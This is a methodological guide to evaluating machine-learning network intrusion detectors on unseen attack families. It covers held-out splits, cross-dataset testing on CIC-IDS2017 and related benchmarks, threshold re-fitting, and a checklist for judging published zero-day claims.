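A single score may not show how well a detector recognizes a familiar attack family on another network. Magán-Carrión and colleagues compared only classes that all three of their datasets contain. Their random forest trained on NSL-KDD had an AUROC of 0.942 on denial of service in UNSW-NB15 when they condensed each dataset into 10,000 observations, and 0.460 when they used 20,000. The first result alone would suggest that detection of this family transfers well.

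Each of the other causes needs its own check:

| Suspected cause | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Fewer features | Repeat the test within the first dataset, using only the shared features |
| A different flow program | Run one program over both sets of packets, or both programs over the same packets |
| Different benign traffic | Compare the false-positive rates on the two networks at the same threshold |
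| Wrong labels | Repeat the test on corrected releases, or inspect the packets behind a sample of errors |

Hossain, Khan and colleagues' study shows why the first check matters. Their models used all the features when tested within a dataset but only seven when tested across datasets, so part of the drop from 95% to 38% may come from the lost features. They acknowledge this but do not report a within-dataset test with the same seven features. They also replaced the names of protocols and services with numbers, without stating whether both datasets used the same numbering. If they did not, the number for TCP in one dataset could mean UDP in the other, which might help explain why the forest did worse than guessing.

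Hakim and colleagues' WUSTL-IIoT results have a similar weakness. That dataset has different devices and attacks from the training data, lacks TCP flags, and records whole flows instead of single packets. It is impossible to tell from the low scores which of these differences mattered most.

### Two datasets from the same makers

The two CIC datasets are easy to compare because the same institute made both. Verkerken and colleagues point out that it generated the benign traffic in both with the same simulated user profiles. They consider this an advantage because a detector that learned normal behaviour from one dataset should recognise it in the other. However, the AUROC in their results fell to between 0.58 and 0.77, which casts doubt on that assumption.

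UNSW-NB15, ToN-IoT and BoT-IoT also come from a single research group. Layeghy and Portmann argue that the three are still a valid test of generalisation, because the networks behind them were set up very differently.

They measured how much each feature contributed to a model's predictions. When they trained an Extra-Trees model on BoT-IoT and tested it on ToN-IoT, only the highest time-to-live value in a flow had any effect. The model classified flows with low values as benign and flows with high values as attacks. It reached an F1 of 85.5% on ToN-IoT, compared with 78.0% for flagging everything, so the rule worked to some extent in both networks. Since time-to-live reflects the sending machine, the most likely explanation is that the group set up its attack machines in similar ways in both testbeds. A testbed artefact can therefore raise scores on a cross-dataset test if both testbeds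 share it.

Related datasets are better for exposing a bad detector than for confirming a good one. If a detector trained on one dataset fails on another with the same makers, tools and user profiles, it will probably fail on a less similar network too. If it succeeds, the researcher should repeat the test on a dataset from another group, preferably one with different attack tools and real benign traffic.

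### Re-fitting the threshold on local benign traffic

A threshold that flags 1% of benign flows on one network may flag far more on another. Campos's random forest, for instance, flagged 11% of the 2018 benign flows. An operator who installed such a detector would raise the threshold until the number of alerts was manageable, which requires no labelled attacks.

Re-fitting the threshold is fair under the same conditions. The researcher must set it without using the attack flows, on benign flows from the second network that were recorded before the test flows and kept out of the test. Verkerken and colleagues break this rule for their F1 scores by using the threshold that gives the highest F1. As a result, the one-class machine flagged practically everything in the 2017 data, where 74% of the test flows were attacks.

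However, local traffic is seldom certain to be benign. Suppose a researcher sets a detector's threshold so that 1% of 10,000 supposedly benign flows trigger alerts, but 200 of those flows belong to an unnoticed port scan and score higher than all the others. All 100 alerts then come from the scan. The other 100 scan flows fall below the threshold, so the detector will keep missing about half of that scan's traffic.

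A new threshold also can't fix a detector that ranks attacks poorly against benign traffic. If a detector catches a share t of attacks at a false-positive rate f, its AUROC is at least t × (1 − f). Verkerken and colleagues' autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.643 when it was moved from the 2017 to the 2018 data, so at a 1% false-positive rate it could catch at most 0.643 / 0.99, or 65%, of the attack flows, however the threshold was chosen. The true figure may be far lower.

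The researcher should report results at both the original and the re-fitted threshold. Results at the original threshold show how the detector performs if installed as it is, and results at the re-fitted threshold show how well the model still ranks attacks above benign traffic. If the model detects 20% of SSH guessing at both thresholds, it has a problem that tuning the threshold locally won't solve.

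Apruzzese and colleagues would go further and always train on benign traffic from the network that the detector will protect, because networks vary so much. This is reasonable advice for an operator, but the test then no longer shows whether the detector can cope with unfamiliar benign traffic. The training attacks may still come from another network, which brings back the risk that the detector learns to tell the two networks apart.

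Adding labelled local attacks changes the test even more. When Hakim and colleagues added 14,805 labelled Gotham records to their decision tree's training data, its F1 on Gotham rose from 0.170 to 0.638. Their small convolutional network did not improve with any amount of extra data. To test on unseen attacks, a researcher would have to remove the held-out family from those local records too.

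## A fair split built step by step, and how to check a published claim

CIC-IDS2017 works well as an example because its makers published a timetable of the attacks, and Liu and colleagues published a corrected release along with its labeling code. The flow counts below come from Zaro's cleaned version of that release unless another source is named.

### Listing the attacks

The researcher starts with the timetable from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity and notes when each attack ran, which machine launched it and which machine it hit.

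| Family | Recorded | Attacker | Target | Flows after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (DoS) | Wednesday 9:47–11:23, four tools | Kali machine | Web server | 171,634 |
| Distributed denial of service (DDoS) | Friday 15:56–16:16 | Three Windows 8.1 machines | Web server | 95,144 |
| Port scans | Thursday, between 15:04 and 15:45 | Compromised Vista machine | Other office machines | 7,695 in total |
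| | Friday 13:55–15:29 | Kali machine | Web server | |
| Password guessing | Tuesday 9:20–10:20 (FTP), 14:00–15:00 (SSH) | Kali machine | Web server | 6,933 |
| Botnet | Friday 10:02–11:02 | Kali machine | Five Windows machines | 736 |
| Web attacks | Thursday 9:20–10:42 | Kali machine | Web server | 104 |
| Infiltration | Thursday 14:19–15:45 | Kali machine | Vista and Mac machines | 36 |
| Heartbleed | Wednesday 15:12–15:32 | Kali machine | Older Ubuntu server | 11 |

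The timetable gives the attackers' public addresses, but the firewall replaced these with its own internal address, 172.16.0.1, before passing traffic to the web server. Flows from the Kali machine and the three Windows machines therefore share a source address and can be distinguished only by time. The researcher should use each flow's addresses and start time to assign it a campaign label, then keep those fields in a separate file that the detector never receives.

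### Cleaning the flows

| Stage | Flows left |
|---|---|
| Original release, complete rows only | 2,827,876 |
| Corrected release, complete rows only | 2,099,971 |
| Without 384,746 exact copies and 28 flows with conflicting labels | 1,715,197 |
| Without web attacks, infiltration and Heartbleed | 1,715,046 |

The first row is the sum of Campos's class counts for the original release. Many papers still quote counts from that release. *A Review of Various Datasets for Machine Learning Algorithm-Based Intrusion Detection System* (2025), for example, lists 5,499 flows for the slow-connection tool Slowhttptest, but only 1,742 remained after Engelen and colleagues corrected the data. A researcher who planned sample sizes from the review would expect about three times as many flows as the corrected data contains.

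Two of Zaro's cleaning steps need a small change for a held-out test. One relabels "attempted" attacks, in which the attacker sent no data, as benign. If DoS is the held-out family, its failed connections stay in training as examples of harmless traffic. Engelen and colleagues found 3,367 such flows for Slowhttptest alone. Zaro trained on only 80,000 benign flows, so perhaps 190 of these attempted flows were included, and the effect on those results was probably small. Setting all attempted flows aside avoids the problem.

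The second change is to remove exact copies within each campaign first, and then delete any test flow that has an identical copy in training. Zaro removed copies across the whole dataset, so only one copy remains of a scan flow that occurs on both Thursday and Friday, and that copy could end up in either campaign.

### Choosing what to hold out

Before training any model, the researcher decides which attacks to hold out together. DoS and DDoS are probably closely related, so the researcher holds out each one in its own run and both in a third. The researcher also holds out Thursday's port scan with Friday's, and SSH password guessing with FTP password guessing.

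| Run | Held out | Flows held out | Attack flows left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0 | 282,142 |
| 2 | DoS | 171,634 | 110,508 |
| 3 | DDoS | 95,144 | 186,998 |
| 4 | DoS and DDoS | 266,778 | 15,364 |
| 5 | Port scans | 7,695 | 274,447 |
| 6 | Password guessing | 6,933 | 275,209 |
| 7 | Botnet | 736 | 281,406 |

Run 4 removes 95% of the attack flows, so its low score could come from having too few examples instead of from the missing floods. To rule this out, every run should train on the same number of attack flows. If 70% of each family goes into training, run 4 has 10,754 attack flows (5,386 port scans, 4,853 password guesses and 515 botnet flows). The other runs can also draw 10,754, spread as evenly across families as the small families allow. Within DoS, the researcher should draw equally from the four tools, or nearly all the DoS flows will come from Hulk.

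The groups may still miss a related attack if its name doesn't suggest the connection. A transfer table made with a simple model before the main runs can reveal it.

### Dividing the flows

Benign traffic is easy to divide by time. Using the first 60% for training, the next 10% for setting the threshold and the last 30% for testing gives 859,742, 143,290 and 429,872 flows in the cleaned data. Moving each cut to the nearest night changes these counts somewhat but keeps a user's session from falling on both sides of a cut.

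The attacks are harder to split, because run 1 needs a score on attack types that the detector has trained on, preferably from a new campaign. Only port scans come from two machines on two days, so the detector can train on Friday's scans and be tested on Thursday's. DDoS and the botnet ran once each, as did each DoS tool, so holding out a DoS tool tests the detector on a new tool instead of a new campaign.

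For these families, the researcher has to train on the first 70% of each campaign and test on the rest. Hulk ran for 17 minutes, so its test flows come from the last few minutes of a flood the detector was trained on. The paper should report this score as a ceiling. The held-out runs use the same test flows, so they differ from run 1 only in their training data.

### Threshold, repeated runs and a second dataset

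The researcher sets each model's threshold using the 143,290 benign flows reserved for this. At a false-positive rate of 1%, 1,433 of these flows score above the threshold, and at 0.1%, 143 do. At 0.01%, only 14 do, which is too few to set the threshold reliably. The researcher then measures the actual false-positive rate on the 429,872 later flows.

Seven runs with five random seeds each produce 35 trained models per detector. The seeds should change the sample of training flows and the model's starting values, but not the groups or the time cuts.

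Testing on the second dataset requires no further training, since the 35 models only have to score new flows. Liu and colleagues' published instructions use the same flow program and settings for the corrected versions of both datasets. Campos counted about 63 million flows in the corrected 2018 release, but a sample from every campaign is enough here.

The labels also need matching. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *IDS 2018* page lists seven attack scenarios, none of them a port scan, so the port scans that Zaro scored there presumably come from the infiltration scenario. FTP guessing and Slowhttptest should be left out because their flows in that dataset are only refused connections.

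### Classes too small to score

With only 11 Heartbleed flows, each one changes the detection rate by 9 percentage points. The 104 web-attack flows consist of 73 password guesses, 18 cross-site scripting flows and 13 SQL injections, and the 36 infiltration flows come from a few episodes on one afternoon. A researcher can report that a detector flagged, say, 7 of 11 Heartbleed flows. Converting that count to a percentage and averaging it with the rates for other attacks would give those 11 flows as much weight as 171,634 DoS flows.

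### The four-cell table

Each family now has four detection rates, which differ in whether the family was in training and whether the test traffic comes from the training network.

| | Same network | Other network |
|---|---|---|
| Known attack | Whether these features and this model can detect the attack at all | Whether the model still recognises the attack among different machines and users |
| Unseen attack | Whether training on other attacks helps, possibly through traits of the test network | Whether it helps when those traits have changed |

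The next table is a filled-in example with invented numbers. It shows the share of DoS flows that a detector flags at a 1% false-positive rate, with the threshold re-fitted on benign traffic from each network.

| Training attacks | CIC-IDS2017 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All families | 99% | 91% |
| All except DoS and DDoS | 78% | 34% |

Within each column, only the training attacks change, so the differences show the effect of novelty. Leaving out both flood families lowers the score by 21 points on the familiar network and 57 on the other one. In the top row, the score for a known attack drops 8 points when the network changes, so the 2018 features and labels evidently work.

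In the bottom row, detection of the unseen attack falls 44 points after the same change of network. The difference between 44 and 8 suggests, but does not prove, that part of the 78% came from something peculiar to the 2017 network. The difference could also arise because a known attack usually scores far above the threshold, so a small shift in the traffic hardly matters, while an unseen attack may score just above it and drop below. Testing one-feature rules on the 2017 data would help decide between the two explanations.

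The comparison between 99% and 34% is the least useful, since the attack and the network both change.

If the top left figure is low, the attack may not be detectable from flow records, and the rest of the table is little help in judging the effect of novelty. A low top right figure, such as the 49% F1 of Hossain and colleagues' random forest, makes the bottom right figure just as hard to interpret.

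Run 2 adds a third row, in which DDoS stays in training. Suppose the detector then catches 97% of DoS flows on the 2017 network and 70% on the 2018 one. Keeping this one related attack in training raised the scores by 19 and 36 points. A paper that reported only the 97% would be giving the result from the easiest version of the test.

### Wording a claim

A score supports a claim only as broad as the gap between the held-out attack and whatever stayed in training.

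| Claim | What the researcher must hold out | What else the paper needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Detects a new run of a known tool" | A whole campaign | Another campaign of the same tool in training |
| "Detects a new tool for a known technique" | Every flow from one tool, such as Slowloris | The name of the related tool left in training, here Slowhttptest |
| "Detects a new technique in a known family" | Every tool that uses the technique | A written rule for what counts as the same technique |
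| "Detects a family unlike any in training" | The family and every sibling that descriptions, distances and transfer tables reveal | Scores for several such families, on two networks |
| "Detects zero-day attacks" | Exploitation of a flaw that defenders did not know about when the training traffic was recorded | The dates of the recording and of the disclosure |

The common benchmarks do not provide evidence for the last claim, so authors who use them should instead state which attacks they left out of training. With the invented numbers, a fair sentence would be: "Trained on CIC-IDS2017 without DoS or DDoS traffic, the detector flagged 34% of DoS flows in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (22% to 41% over five runs) at a false-positive rate of 1%."

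Claims of failure need the same care, and should name the detectors and datasets they cover, as Zaro's does.

### Eight questions for a published claim

A reader can check most papers with these questions. The first three need only the data section and the dataset's timetable.

1. **What did the authors leave out of training?** A warning sign is a "zero-day" score with no list of the missing classes, or a validation set that still contains them.
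2. **Which related attacks stayed in?** Look for the same tool, technique or target in the timetable. DDoS held out while Hulk stays in is the classic case.
3. **Which release of the data did they use?** The counts reveal it. About 231,000 Hulk flows or 128,000 DDoS flows in CIC-IDS2017 mean the original release, with its errors.
4. **How did they divide the flows?** "Shuffled", "stratified" or a bare "70/30" usually means that campaigns fall on both sides, which flatters the known-attack score.
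5. **How many false alarms did the detector raise?** Suspect any paper that gives accuracy, F1 or AUROC for the unseen attack but no false-positive rate.
6. **Did the held-out attack influence the design?** Features, weights or thresholds that change with the held-out class are the sign.
7. **How many runs and campaigns lie behind the score?** Be wary of a single percentage with two decimals from a few dozen flows.
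8. **What did the authors compare it with?** The table for unseen attacks should include a simple model and a second network. A "cross-dataset" result from a model retrained on the second dataset does not count.

The abstract alone often shows why question 5 matters. Abdullah, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Hybrid Framework for Principal Component Analysis–Extreme Gradient Boosting*, report 98% accuracy on UNSW-NB15 and an average detection rate of 82% on held-out classes. Their system first classifies flows with XGBoost, then passes those it does not flag to a one-class support vector machine. The second stage can only add alerts, so the 82% means little without the two stages' combined false-positive rate.

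### The questions applied to one paper

Nithin, Shidaganti and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Hybrid Intrusion Detection for Realistic Zero-Day Attacks*, combined a random forest, XGBoost and an autoencoder by adding up their weighted scores. They tested it on CIC-IDS2017, holding out three attack families in turn.

| Held out | Flows tested | Caught | Accuracy | Model with most weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
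| Web attacks | 2,143 | 85.3% | 93.8% | XGBoost |
| DDoS | 3,000 | 64.4% | 82.1% | None (balanced) |
| Infiltration | 36 | 88.9% | 94.3% | Autoencoder |

The paper does well on question 1. Nithin and colleagues removed whole attack families from training, named them, and fitted the scaling on training data only. They also reported a weak result, 64.4% on DDoS, alongside a near-perfect score on known attacks.

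On question 2, the training data for the DDoS test still included attacks from the other denial-of-service tools. The 64.4% is modest even with that help, since Zaro's detectors caught every DDoS flow under similar conditions. The training data for the infiltration test apparently still included port scans.

The largest problem appears under question 3. Nithin and colleagues sensibly wanted others to be able to reproduce their work, so they used the original files, but those files contain the faults that later releases corrected. Their data has 2,143 web-attack flows, while the corrected release has 104. In most of the extra flows, the attacker sent no data, so the 85.3% mainly measures how well the system recognises nearly empty connections.

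For question 4, they removed duplicates and then split the flows 70:15:15, with no mention of campaigns. This split probably inflates the 99.9% accuracy on known attacks, but it cannot put a held-out family back into training.

The paper gives no false-positive rate for the held-out tests (question 5), but we can estimate it from the other figures. The DDoS results fit a test set with 3,000 benign flows, of which the system flagged 3. If the other two tests also used 3,000 benign flows, the system flagged about 5 in the web-attack test and 168 in the infiltration test. The false-positive rates would then be 0.1% for DDoS, 0.2% for web attacks and 5.6% for infiltration. The infiltration test, which had the best detection rate of the three, would also have had more than 30 times as many false alarms as either of the others. At that rate, a network with a million benign flows a day would have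 about 56,000 false alarms a day.

Question 6 applies to the weights because they change depending on which attack family is held out. A defender cannot give the autoencoder more weight for infiltration without knowing that infiltration is coming. Nithin and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not choose its weights automatically, and they describe the differences as an analysis of how the three models respond. They do not report how one fixed set of weights would have performed on all three families.

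On question 7, the detector caught 32 of 36 infiltration flows, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 75% to 96% even if the flows were independent. Nithin and colleagues warn against generalising from so few flows. They describe no repeated runs. When they ran the detector on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, it caught 86.9% of web attacks instead of 85.3%, a difference of 35 flows that they do not explain.

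The paper compares the combined system with its parts only on known attacks, where XGBoost alone was slightly more accurate (99.92% against 99.90%). This doesn't show whether combining the models helps with unseen attacks. The paper also includes no test on a second network.

The results support a narrower claim than the title makes, that on the original CIC-IDS2017 the system caught 64% of DDoS flows after training on related attacks. They also support the paper's argument that near-perfect scores on known attacks are weak evidence of how well a system detects unseen ones.

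Wilkie and colleagues' evaluation is much more careful, but it does not fully settle whether the held-out attacks are new. They averaged 20 runs, tested for statistical significance, published their code, kept the held-out classes out of tuning and compared their method with ten others on those classes. They also name testing across networks as future work. But two other web attacks stayed in training when SQL injection was held out, and the four methods trained on attacks score about the same on SQL injection, with AUROCs from 0.992 to 0.998. The seven methods trained only on benign traffic score from 0.686 to 0.884. Among the four, Wilkie and colleagues' detector is clearly ahead only on Heartbleed, one of the smallest classes in the data, where its AUROC is 0.996 and the next best is 0.781.

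### What the stricter test costs

The extra training takes little time for models of this size. Zaro's main experiment also had seven training set-ups per detector and seed, and took 76 minutes on one rented graphics processor, including the tests on altered attacks. Large neural networks would take much longer, so their developers could reasonably use three seeds and fewer held-out families.

Missing campaign labels are harder to work around. For CIC-IDS2017, researchers can derive usable labels from the timetable and the addresses with a few hours of work. Other datasets may lack timestamps altogether. Campos argues that such a dataset may be unsuitable and that researchers should not weaken an evaluation to suit it. That argument holds for scores on known attacks. Researchers can still use a dataset without campaign labels to show that a detector fails on an unseen family, but they can't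 measure how much of the failure comes from novelty.

The test also reduces the 14 attack labels in CIC-IDS2017 to five families large enough to score, or four if the two kinds of flood count as one. An average over four families is a weak basis for predicting how a detector will do on the next attack, but scoring the 14 labels separately would not give 14 independent tests, because some belong to the same family.

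Authors may worry most about looking worse than their competitors. Campos cites papers that report scores of 98% or more on these benchmarks, including one whose decision tree scored 100% on a random split of UNSW-NB15. A score of 34% from a fair split looks poor beside those. Reporting the random-split score as well, clearly labelled, keeps a paper comparable with earlier work. A researcher who can add only one step to the usual procedure should hold out DoS and DDoS together, because this takes one more training run and keeps the most obviously related attack out of the training data.
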